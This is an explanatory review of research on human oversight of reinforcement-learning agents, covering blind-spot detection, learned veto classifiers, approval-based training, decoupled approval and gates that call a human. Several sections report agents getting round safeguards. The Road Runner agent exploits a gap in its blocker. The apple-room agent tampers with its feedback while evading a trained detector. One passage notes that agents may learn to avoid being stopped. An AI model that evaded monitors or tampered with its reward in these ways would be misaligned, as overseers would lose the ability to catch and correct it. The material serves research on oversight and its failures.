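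With the lenient oracle, approval reduced queries from 23% to 5% but eliminated all the benefit of asking. Corrections gave the best result and used fewer queries than demonstrations alone, but someone had to watch the agent to provide them.

Even a query rate of 14% could be a heavy burden if each query interrupts the person separately. But the queries would probably come in groups, because the bird is near a copper pipe for several moves in a row.

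### How correct answers made the agent worse

Suppose a bad fruit starts falling eight columns to the right of the paddle in Catcher. The demonstrator moves left, away from it, whereas the agent would have moved right because it learned in the simulator to approach every fruit. One step to the right does no damage at that distance.

An agent that learns from demonstrations alone labels its step unacceptable. When it later reaches a similar state, it asks for help and the oracle tells it to move left. The label is wrong, but it keeps the agent away from the fruit.

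If the agent asks for approval, the lenient oracle correctly replies that the step is acceptable. The agent then moves right without asking, and does the same at seven columns and at six. Eventually it gets close to the fruit, where the demonstrator never went. It has no labels there, so it hasn't learned to ask, and it moves directly beneath the fruit.

This failure occurs partly because the oracle judges each action as if the agent will act optimally afterwards. It can therefore approve a step towards a bad fruit, which would be harmless if the agent then turned round, but this agent will keep going. A person who approves actions one at a time could make the same mistake unless they know what the agent will do next.

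Approval also affects the threshold. Suppose the agent disagrees with the demonstrator in 250 of 1,000 states, and the lenient oracle approves the agent's action in 240 of them. The estimated share of blind spots could fall from about 25% to about 1%. The threshold would then rise until the agent flagged only 1% of states.

The same thing happened in FlappyBird. The demonstrator flew low on the way to a copper pipe, and the lenient oracle approved the mismatches from the start of the approach. The agent then flew high without asking. This explains why it asked so rarely, but not why it scored lower than an agent that never asked. Perhaps occasional help kept the bird in the air longer, so it collected more penalties.

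*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) offers a way to measure such gaps in coverage. It uses "blind-spot mass" in a different sense, to mean the share of an agent's working time spent in states that appear fewer than a chosen number of times in its records. If an agent spends 15% of its time in states with fewer than five records, good results in the other 85% can't show that it will do well in those states. Approving mismatches doesn't reduce this share, because it only adds judgements about states already in the records.

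A lower threshold would make the agent more cautious. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose settings that treat missing a blind spot and asking needlessly as equally bad, although a mistake in these games can lose 100 points. They note that the threshold could be lowered where errors are worse than queries. To set it well, a designer would also need to know how often a blind spot leads to harm. If one large white vehicle in twenty is an ambulance, then even when the agent is certain it has a blind spot, the risk of a mistake is only 5% on each encounter. A lower threshold still might not help near the bad fruit, where the random forest has no examples from which to judge the risk.

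### New states and more varied demonstrations

In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, a longer version of the study, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) report the same scores and again find that reviewing mismatches made performance worse. They then tried to give the agent information about states it had not visited.

Corrections also leave a gap in the labels, because the oracle stops the agent before it reaches the most dangerous states. If the agent later starts a game close to a bad fruit, it hasn't learned to ask for approval. The researchers used the corrections to estimate where each action leads, then extended every unacceptable label to states the agent would probably have reached a few steps later. This can mislabel some safe states, but it improved the results in both games. In Catcher, the agent did about as well as one that had collected its labels by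 entering dangerous states without being corrected.

The researchers supplemented demonstrations with a limited period of corrections. They started with 250 demonstration labels in Catcher and 1,000 in FlappyBird, then added increasing numbers of correction labels. Performance improved in both games, considerably so in Catcher. The person has to watch the agent for a while, but spends that time on states the agent is likely to visit.

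The follow-up also tested a demonstrator who chose at random among acceptable actions instead of always taking the best one. Separately, the researchers cut short the agent's training in the simulator. These are the results in Catcher with 50,000 labels, which would take a person about 69 hours to provide at five seconds each.

| Demonstrator's actions | Agent's training | Accuracy of combined labels | Reward | Queries |
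|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Full | 48% | 44.9 | 29% |
| Any acceptable | Full | 93% | −9.7 | 15% |
| Best | Shortened | 39% | 53.9 | 51% |
| Any acceptable | Shortened | 94% | 17.7 | 9% |

The more varied demonstrations produced many more mismatches but made the labels much more accurate. When the demonstrator always takes the best action, some safe states have no mismatches and others have a few harmless ones. The Dawid-Skene algorithm wrongly groups the safe states with mismatches with the blind spots. When the demonstrator varies its actions, harmless mismatches appear in all the safe states, and the algorithm can distinguish blind spots by their higher mismatch rate.

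But the more accurate labels led to lower rewards, just as they had with approval. The fully trained agent asked about half as often, and its reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The forest had become much better at ranking states, with its chance of rating a random blind spot as riskier than a random safe state rising from 60% to 96%. But the algorithm underestimated the share of blind spots, so the threshold was too high. When the researchers supplied the true share, the agent that learned from varied demonstrations got a much higher reward than the one that learned from the best actions.

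Nobody would know the true share in practice, so the researchers used a third of the available labels for demonstrations of the best actions, to get a cautious estimate of it. They used the rest for varied demonstrations, to train the forest. Combining the two kinds did much better than using varied demonstrations alone.

The paper concludes that changing both the demonstrator and the agent's training improved performance more than changing either one alone. The rewards only partly support this, because the combined change earned 17.7, which is better than the −9.7 from one of the single changes but well below the 53.9 from the other. However, it needed queries for only 9% of actions instead of 51%.

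All these results come from simulated oracles. The researchers left tests with people to future work, and expected people to provide less data and react too slowly to correct an action immediately. When a correction comes late, an agent might attribute it to the wrong action.

### Explaining mismatches without asking

An agent may be able to tell that some differences between its behaviour and a demonstrator's are harmless by considering what the demonstrator was responding to. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) studies a car that learned to ignore ambulances, which its sensors can detect, because its simulator had none. The human demonstrator also has a blind spot and drives badly near trucks.

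The system trains a model to predict the human's actions and finds which features the model needs beyond those the agent already uses. If the agent and the human disagree when one of these features is present, the system labels the state as a blind spot for the agent. Otherwise, it attributes the disagreement to human error. It then gives control to the agent or the human, whichever has the lower predicted risk.

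This feature test could give a different result from approval near a bad fruit or an ambulance. A lenient judge approves an early step towards danger because the step itself does no harm. The feature test would keep the human's warning as long as the agent could already detect the danger, because the human was responding to something the agent ignored.

The system did almost as well as the best possible division of control in a version of Catcher and in a driving simulation. To do this, it had to select the right features. The trees were green in the driving simulator but red in the real-world version, and a system that used every feature treated the red trees as a sign of danger and gave the human control all the time. The method also depends on having a useful feature to select. If the car's sensors recognised only 30% of ambulances, it would hand over control only in those cases. The method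 also doesn't cover situations that are blind spots for both the agent and the human.

Random slips also cause misleading mismatches. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these slips from blind spots in an experiment with people. Participants played the flawed agent, preparing dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked identical. About 24% of their actions were errors, 7% because they confused salt with sugar and 17% for other reasons, such as forgetting an ingredient.

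The model used these errors to infer which ingredients each person couldn't tell apart. It identified the exact combination about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. A version that assumed people made almost no random slips did very poorly, because it treated the slips as evidence of more ingredients they couldn't tell apart. An agent that treats every mismatch with a demonstrator as meaningful risks the same error.

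Newer methods ask the person about what the demonstrations failed to teach. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) identifies features that received too little attention in the demonstrations and asks for feedback about them. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses similar information to revise the robot's initial estimate of what the person wants and to choose which behaviours the person compares. A robot can ask about a feature this way only if its description of the world includes that feature. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) still lists it as a challenge for agents to recognise when they cannot represent what a person is trying to teach them.

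## Can a learned model take over the human's vetoes during training?

A person who corrects an agent as it works can stop a harmful action before it happens, but has to keep watching. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues trained a program to imitate a person's vetoes. It blocked every forbidden action in two Atari video games, but in a third, the agent found a way past it.

### How the blocker learns

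The method, human-intervention reinforcement learning, puts a person between the agent and the game:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the person sees it before it takes effect.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe one to the game instead. The agent receives a penalty in place of its reward.
3. The system records the state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
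4. The researchers pause the game and train a classifier, the Blocker, to predict the person's decisions from the game image and the proposed action.
5. The Blocker replaces the person and checks every action from then on.

The Blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Missing a catastrophic action is worse than blocking a harmless one, so the researchers tried to avoid misses, even if that meant more false alarms. They started with a very low threshold, which blocks many actions, and raised it until the agent could learn the game.

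Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 60 are catastrophic. If the Blocker gives the least obvious catastrophe a score of 0.04, the threshold has to be below 0.04 to stop all 60, even if the Blocker then also stops 900 harmless actions. The agent can still learn as long as it has other ways to play.

### Results in three games

Nothing in an Atari game does real harm, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. Two of the researchers provided the vetoes, for about four and a half hours per game.

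| Game | Forbidden outcome | Catastrophes without oversight | Catastrophes with the person, then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Over 10,000 | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Over 10,000 (5,000 per million frames) | 100 per million frames |

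The agents still learned to play well despite the vetoes. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one the researchers had taught to seek out the forbidden zone.

Saunders and colleagues compared this with penalties alone, where agents lost points for a forbidden action but could still take it. In Pong, the agent never completely stopped entering the forbidden zone, even though the penalty was larger than anything it could win. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on new experience.

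The agent could avoid all three catastrophes at the last moment, so the person only had to recognise the danger and didn't need to be good at the game. Losing a point in Pong is different because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

### Why the blocker failed in Road Runner

In Road Runner, a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it. If the bird dies at the right moment, which the Blocker is supposed to prevent, the agent repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the harder second level.

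An early version of the Blocker kept deaths low for most of the first 16 million frames. The agent then learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote to kill it. This position looked different from others in the game, which is probably why the Blocker didn't detect the danger. Deaths rose almost to the rate of an agent with no oversight.

The agent tried many actions partly at random, and the Blocker failed to stop a few that led to deaths. Those deaths earned extra points, so the learning algorithm made them more frequent. This didn't require the agent to know that the Blocker existed. In this way, a mistake that is rare in the Blocker's test data can become the agent's usual behaviour.

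The researchers checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 2,000 to 100 deaths per million frames, which suggests that errors in the human labels had caused many of the deaths.

### The cost of watching for rare harms

The estimate of just over four hours for Pong came from a general formula for the time a person has to spend watching:

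C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to judge one observation (0.8 seconds in Pong), ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe (166), and N is the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker (120). Saunders and colleagues think a person would always need more than 0.1 seconds per observation. The table keeps N at 120 and shows how the cost grows as catastrophes become rarer.

| Observations per catastrophe | Human time at 0.8 seconds each | Human time at 0.1 seconds each |
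|---|---|---|
| 166 | 4.4 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1,000 | 27 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 10,000 | 267 hours | 33 hours |
| 100,000 | 2,667 hours | 333 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 26,667 hours | 3,333 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the largest figure is more than 13 years of full-time work. If there are several kinds of catastrophe, the person can collect examples of all of them at once, but has to keep watching until there are enough of the rarest kind.

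Some catastrophes also can't occur until the agent has made progress. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off a ledge. The learning algorithms of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room that has a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching that many frames would take at least a year. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years of nonstop watching.

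The formula covers only the examples needed to train a Blocker, and showing that it is reliable takes many more. If a Blocker catches all 120 catastrophes in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, it would have to catch about 3,000 test catastrophes without a miss. Collecting that many would take a person 111 hours of watching at the Pong agent's early catastrophe rate, or 33 working years if only one observation in 100,000 is a catastrophe. Even then, the result would hold only for catastrophes like those in the test, and the Road Runner agent found a new kind.

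There are several ways to reduce the hours of human oversight. A Blocker could learn from fewer examples, or the agent could look for danger early in training, so that the person sees more catastrophes per hour. The person could also leave while the agent is far from danger, although this requires a reliable rule for calling them back.

### Predicting where an action leads

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to train a blocker with less human time. Their agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state and reward for any action. The agent moves at random for 50 episodes to train this model, then plans with it. A person blocks unsafe actions for the first 25 episodes, up to 1,000 steps, before a trained blocker takes over.

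The researchers tested blockers on a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into water. Recall is the share of unsafe actions that the blocker stops, and precision is the share of blocked actions that are unsafe.

| Steps watched by a person | Recall with dynamics model | Precision with dynamics model | Recall without | Precision without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 69% | 98% | 53% |
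| 750 | 92% | 80% | 100% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 81% | 96% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |

The dynamics model mainly reduced false alarms. Prakash and colleagues think their blocker was trained on a better range of situations because the agent explored more randomly. If so, some of the benefit may come from the random moves, since the person was overseeing the agent during that phase.

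With a blocker trained on 1,000 steps, the agent fell into the water 22 times during training, compared with 157 times for an agent that had a blocker but no dynamics model. In a simpler grid with fire, the figures were 7 and 54. The blocker had stopped every unsafe action in its test on the water grid, but it did not catch everything during training. These grids also provide little evidence about rare harms. The simpler one has 16 squares and four possible moves, so a person could judge all 64 combinations in under a minute.

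A dynamics model can also help with catastrophes that an agent can't avoid at the last moment. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) use one to simulate several steps ahead before each action. Four blockers, all trained on human labels, estimate the danger at every simulated step. If their average estimate is too high at any step, a planner immediately chooses a different action.

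In one task, a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. Its top speed is 0.025 units per step, and it can slow down by only 0.002 units per step each step, so it needs 13 steps to stop from top speed. A blocker that checked only the next action failed to keep the puck out. Simulating further ahead almost eliminated catastrophes, but once the simulation was long enough to allow for braking, making it longer helped little.

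The person only had to label contact with the obstacle, and the dynamics model identified the earlier actions that led to it. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, but the person still worked for about three hours on the simpler tasks, enough time for 108,000 labels, and about five hours on the harder ones. Each judgement was easier than in the Atari experiment, but the total time was only somewhat lower on the simpler tasks and slightly higher on the harder ones.

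To keep the total that low, Xu and colleagues sometimes started the agent near the obstacle. They also hid the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent wouldn't learn to stay away too soon. This is reasonable in a simulator, but starting a real car in front of a pedestrian would be too dangerous, so they suggest using existing accident records instead.

### Automatic corrections on real robots

Newer work has moved from games to real robot arms, where people spend most of their time making corrections. UniIntervene, a June 2026 system from Deng, Gao and colleagues, steps in when a robot stops making progress. It estimates V, how close the task is to completion on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate. It then multiplies the total by 1 − V to get a score, so a delay near the end counts for less. For example, ignoring a discount for older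 steps, if the robot should gain 0.02 per step but gains nothing for ten steps, the shortfall is 0.2. The score is then 0.14 if V is 0.3 and 0.02 if V is 0.9.

When the score is high enough, the system finds a similar failure in its records and steers the robot towards a state from which an earlier attempt made progress. Across five tasks, this reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the success rate rose from 81% to 88%. The researchers conclude that slow, unproductive exploration takes up more of people's time than catastrophes do. They say people are still needed for rare or unsafe failures, so the system saves people a lot of work but doesn't replace their veto.

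Before training began, UniIntervene learned when to step in, and its rules did not change as the robot improved. Its successor, UniIntervene++, keeps learning and regularly withholds help to test what the robot can do alone. As the robot learned to move a ring, the share of time under its own control rose from 36% to 91%. In the five-task comparison, Lin and colleagues report that people controlled 0.77% of steps with UniIntervene++ and 18.84% with UniIntervene.

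This reduction depends on good automatic controllers. These controllers or people were in control for an average of 56% of training steps. One controller carries out a structured plan of movements and grips for the task. When the researchers removed this controller and provided no human help, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested.

Interventions can also distort what a robot learns. If a person rescues the robot and it then succeeds, the learning algorithm may credit the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot system that prevents this by giving actions before the takeover no credit for the success. The paper also warns that an agent rewarded for finishing its task may learn to avoid being stopped, although some learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, don't have this problem.

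### An agent that outgrows its supervisor

If an agent only copies a person's judgements, that person's knowledge may limit its performance. Frye and Feige (2019), in *Parenting*, proposed a way to avoid this limit. A person, called the parent, answers questions before the agent acts in unfamiliar places, and later compares recordings of its behaviour.

The agent pauses to ask with probability pᶠ, where f is the number of questions it has already asked in the same surroundings. It therefore always asks the first time. After five questions, it asks on about 3% of visits if p is 0.5 and about 95% if p is 0.99. Each question offers two possible actions, and the parent can choose one, accept both or reject both.

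Frye and Feige tested this on an island where the agent dies if it falls into the water. These are the averages over 1,000 trials, up to the point where the agent had learned the best route.

| Training method | Deaths | Questions before acting | Comparisons of recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 2,300 | None | None |
| Recordings only | 47 | None | 51 |
| Both, with p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
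| Both, with p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The parent answered about 50 questions in both the recordings-only version and the most cautious one, but deaths fell from 47 in the first to fewer than one in the second because its questions came before the action.

Frye and Feige gradually make the recordings longer so that the agent can outperform the parent. In one experiment, the agent has ten steps to water dry plants. The parent habitually walks clockwise round the garden, which waters about two plants. But when the parent compares single steps, it prefers one that waters a plant, even if the step is anticlockwise. The agent learns to take such steps, then presents recordings of two steps, then three, then four. After 1,000 comparisons at each length, it scores close to the maximum. A parent taking five seconds per comparison would need about five and a half hours.

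This works because the parent only has to recognise a better result. Let V₀(s) be the reward the parent could earn from state s by following its own habits. With recordings of T steps, the agent learns to choose the action that gives

V_T(s) = max [r + V_{T−1}(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. Each extra step lets the agent improve on the parent's plan a little further ahead.

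Longer recordings could also help with the problem in Catcher, where a judge approved a harmless first step towards bad fruit without knowing that the agent would keep going. A longer recording would show the next few steps. However, the parent in these experiments was a program that calculated every answer perfectly. A person might miss a small improvement, or approve a recording that ends just before something goes wrong.

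### Approval as the goal

A veto removes some of an agent's options, and the agent pursues its usual reward with the rest. Approval can instead be the agent's only goal. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced such a method, called TAMER. A trainer watches the agent and signals whether its behaviour is good or bad. A model learns to predict this feedback for each state and action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

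A TAMER agent doesn't add up future approval, because the trainer is supposed to have already considered the long-term effects of each action. It also learns nothing from silence, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. The Blocker, however, learns from vetoes and treats silence as a sign that the action was acceptable, so if the person looks away and misses a catastrophic action, it learns to classify that action as safe.

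*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to agents that learn from images. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play an Atari bowling game. The system applied each feedback signal to actions from the previous 0.2 to 4 seconds, since trainers often waited to see how many pins fell. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes, and six of the nine finished with a better score than their trainer. Leading reinforcement learning methods of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of 270, even after days of training.

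Approval can teach an agent quickly, even when the trainer isn't good at the task. But in TAMER the trainer reacts after the agent acts, so TAMER can't prevent the first catastrophe. A mistake in TAMER's model can also change what the agent is trying to do, whereas a false alarm from a Blocker rules out one action.

### Why agents find the errors in an approval model

An agent that takes the action with the highest predicted approval will tend to choose one that the model overrates. Suppose a person would rate all the available actions equally, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the model overrates the highest-scoring action by about 1.5 points when there are ten actions and by about 3.2 points when there are 1,000. The overrating grows, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases, because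 the largest of 1,000 errors is usually bigger than the largest of ten.

A TAMER trainer who is still watching can correct these errors by giving negative feedback whenever the agent chooses a bad action. Once the trainer leaves, any remaining errors go uncorrected, and each further round of training gives the agent another chance to find them.

A model can agree with every human judgement and still lead to harm. Frye and Feige describe an agent that can reach its goal in five steps by pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck, or in seven steps without doing damage. One reward model gives 1 point for the goal, −1 for the damage and 0 otherwise. A second model also subtracts 1 point at every step.

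| Route | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps, with damage | 0 | −5 |
| Seven steps, no damage | 1 | −6 |

The first model scores the safe route higher than the damaging one, while the second does the reverse. But they rank any two recordings of equal length the same way, because each model subtracts the same amount from both recordings' scores. Having a person compare such recordings therefore can't show which model is right. Frye and Feige avoid the problem by training the agent to predict the parent's choice of action directly, without a reward model.

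*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when an agent trains against a learned detector. The agent collects apples in a simulated 3D room. The distance between two blocks in the room stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can raise its score by moving them. The researchers trained a detector to recognise this tampering. It caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent that had never trained against it.

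The researchers then penalised a new agent whenever the detector suspected tampering, and ended the episode if the suspicion was strong. The agent eventually learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector. The detector's earlier perfect test result had depended on the agents having no reason to avoid detection. A permission classifier for software agents could face the same problem if developers used its decisions to train an agent.

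### Decoupled approval

Moving the blocks changes the feedback itself, so a more accurate judge wouldn't solve the problem. In ordinary approval training, the agent receives feedback on the action it takes, so if that action corrupts the feedback, the agent learns to repeat it. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one, and asks for feedback on the other.

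Suppose the agent can either collect apples, which has a true approval of 1, or push a block, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 points to the next feedback the agent receives. The agent chooses each action half the time.

| Action judged | True approval | Average feedback in ordinary training | Average feedback when decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect apples | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Push the block | 0 | 10 | 5 |

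In ordinary training, pushing the block appears much better than collecting apples. With decoupled approval, a push inflates the feedback half the time, whichever action the agent asks about. The average feedback for each action therefore rises by 5, and collecting apples still has the higher average. Uesato and colleagues prove that, in one common type of learning algorithm, the corruption cancels out of the average update.

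The comparison used the apple-collecting task. The last row of the table shows the results for an agent that received its true reward directly, so it had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

| Feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, received directly | 6% | 14.8 |

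Most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval. An agent that considers only the approval for its next action has no reason to set up an opportunity to tamper later. Decoupling then reduced tampering to 6%, the same as for the agent that could gain nothing from tampering. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

A person who judges an action before it happens provides similar protection, because the action can't change a judgement already made. Decoupled approval lets the person answer later, without holding up the agent. However, in this experiment a trained network supplied the approval, over about 100 million steps. A person who spent five seconds on each step would need nearly 16 years. In practice, a learned approval model would have to give most of the answers, and decoupling doesn't correct that model's ordinary errors.

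The proof also assumes that tampering changes the feedback on every action by the same amount. This holds when the agent tampers by pushing a block, but not when it persuades a judge that one particular action is good. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of influence violate the assumption.

*MONA* (2025) develops the idea of training an agent to look only one step ahead. The reward for each action combines its immediate result with an overseer's estimate of how much it improves the agent's future prospects. The agent has no reason to begin a long strategy that the overseer doesn't understand, because the early steps would earn no extra approval. A single action could still mislead the overseer, but according to the paper, this is easier to deal with than a harmful plan spread over many steps.

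## How does an agent decide when to call the human?

Once a person stops watching, the agent needs a gate that calls them back in time. Many gates come from research on imitation learning, in which an agent learns its whole policy by copying a person's actions. The box-pushing robot, by contrast, already had a plan and used demonstrations only to learn which of its moves might do damage. An agent that only copies can go badly wrong on a long task. In a well-known remedy, a person labels everything the agent does, and later gates are designed to reduce that labelling without losing its benefits.

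### Why small copying errors grow

In behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, the agent trains on recorded states and learns to predict what the demonstrator did in each. A mistake can take the agent to a state that no demonstration covered. For example, a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane never shows how to get back from the verge, so a car that drifts there has nothing to copy and is likely to make another mistake. An agent that gets one in 1,000 predictions wrong on the recorded states may therefore average more than 0.1 mistakes over a 100-step task.

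In the worst case, the agent gets every step wrong after its first mistake. With an error rate of ε and a task of T steps, the expected number of mistakes is the sum of 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ for t from 1 to T. At an error rate of one in 1,000, this is 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general limit. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the agent makes mistakes at rate ε in the states the expert visits, then

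agent's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

In some tasks, the extra cost really does grow with the square of the length.

### DAgger and the return of constant labelling

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects labels in the states that the agent itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the agent trains on the recording.
2. The agent performs the task, and the expert gives the action they would have taken in every state it visits.
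3. The agent adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains again.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the researchers keep the policy that performs best in a separate test.

The training data now include the agent's own mistakes and the right way to recover from them. If the agent's error rate is ε in the states it visits itself, the limit becomes

agent's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε

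The term u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. With an error rate of one in 1,000 over 100 steps, the limit on the extra cost is 0.3 if u is 3. If a mistake cannot be undone, u can be as large as T, and the limit rises to 10, the same as for plain copying. DAgger therefore helps most when the expert can recover from the agent's mistakes.

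It also brings back the constant work that demonstrations were supposed to avoid. Twenty rounds of ten 100-step runs produce 20,000 states to label, which would take an expert nearly 28 hours at five seconds each. During these runs, a partly trained agent chooses the actions.

### Calling when a state is new or risky

HG-DAgger, a human-gated version of DAgger, reduces the labelling by letting the person take over only when necessary, but the person still has to watch every step. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) introduced a robot-gated alternative, in which the robot decides when to call for help. The user sets the share of steps at which the robot should call, and the robot works out its own thresholds from that.

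The gate uses two scores, novelty and risk. For novelty, five neural networks, each trained on a different sample of the human data, each propose an action. They tend to agree in familiar states, so high variance among their proposals suggests the state is new. For risk, another network estimates the robot's chance of completing the task from its current state, and the risk is 1 minus that estimate. The risk score covers steps that are familiar but leave little room for error, such as threading a ring over a peg.

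With a budget of 1%, the robot sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores from states it has already visited. It calls the person if either score is above its threshold. Each score has its own 1% budget, so the robot can call on nearly 2% of steps.

Suppose the robot has visited 1,000 states, of which ten had a novelty above 0.05 and ten had a risk above 0.60. The ring then catches on the edge of the peg. The five networks output moves of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 centimetres. Their variance is 0.004, which is below 0.05, so the state doesn't count as novel. But the estimated chance of success is 35%, so the risk is 0.65. The robot calls for help because this is above 0.60.

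The robot must meet a stricter rule to take back control, so that it doesn't call again a moment later. The risk must be below the median risk of past states, and the squared difference between the robot's proposed action and the person's must be below its average. If these limits are 0.20 and 0.02, the rescue might go as follows.

| Step | Person's move | Robot's proposal | Squared difference | Risk | Who acts next |
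|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 cm | 0.7 cm | 0.09 | 0.50 | Person |
| 2 | 1.0 cm | 0.9 cm | 0.01 | 0.30 | Person |
| 3 | 1.0 cm | 0.9 cm | 0.01 | 0.15 | Robot |

Hoque and colleagues tested the gate on a simulated version of the ring task. The robots began with 30 demonstrations, then trained for 10,000 steps with a person available. SafeDAgger is an earlier gate that calls the person when it predicts a large difference between the robot's action and the person's. LazyDAgger uses the same prediction but keeps the person in control for longer. The table leaves out the actions in the initial 30 demonstrations.

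| Method | Takeovers in training | Human actions in training | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | 1,317 (15 extra demonstrations) | 24% | Not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% | 85% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% | 55% |
| HG-DAgger (person watches) | 124 | 1,705 | 57% | 100% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% | 100% |

ThriftyDAgger had the best results, but a budget for calls doesn't limit how long each one lasts. The person performed 42% of all the steps, more than twice as many as when they chose when to step in. Under LazyDAgger's burden formula, ThriftyDAgger takes less human time than SafeDAgger only if the two switches of control in each takeover together take longer than about ten actions.

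The extra human actions also gave the robot more to learn from, which may explain part of its success but can't explain all of it. A version without the novelty score used 2,555 human actions, more than HG-DAgger did, yet succeeded alone only 49% of the time.

In a simulated block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger succeeded 52% of the time, slightly less than HG-DAgger's 56%. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without human help in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger and none for behaviour cloning.

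The researchers also tested what people could do with the time they saved. Ten participants supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game between calls. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots, so they couldn't play.

| Method | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found | Time controlling a robot | Length of session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 s | 613 s |
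| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 s | 610 s |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 s | 626 s |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | None | 533 s | 793 s |

With ThriftyDAgger, people completed more robot tasks than when they watched continuously, and had about 42% of the session free for the game. They also reported less frustration and mental effort than with HG-DAgger or SafeDAgger. But supervising three robots still took one person more than half the session, so that person could not have supervised many more.

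### Calling when the expert would disagree

Novelty is an indirect sign of trouble. Five networks can agree on the wrong action, or disagree about something that doesn't matter. In a driving simulator example from Cai and colleagues, the expert saw a need to intervene when the car in front suddenly turned right, but the variance among the networks did not indicate one. Later in training, the variance was high on a bend that the agent could already handle.

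The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) is a gate that learns to predict disagreement between the agent and an expert directly. The expert watches the first two runs and corrects the agent. The gate then learns to score each combination of state and action. The target score is −1 for the expert's action, and +1 for the agent's action if it differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. For example, if the expert brakes hard where the agent would accelerate, the gate learns a score near +1 for accelerating there. Part of a high score also spreads to the states that lead up to the disagreement, so the agent can call the expert before it makes the mistake.

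The agent calls the human expert when its score is above the 95th percentile of the scores from its past states. It takes back control when its action is close enough to the expert's. By definition, about 5% of past states score above this threshold, however good the agent becomes. The expert's share of the work can still fall, because calls get shorter as the agent's actions get closer to the expert's.

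Cai and colleagues compared the methods on driving through heavy traffic and on finding a way through four rooms on a grid. Each method could use at most 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. Every step counted towards this limit with a human-gated method, because the expert had to watch them all, while only the steps under expert control counted with a robot-gated method.

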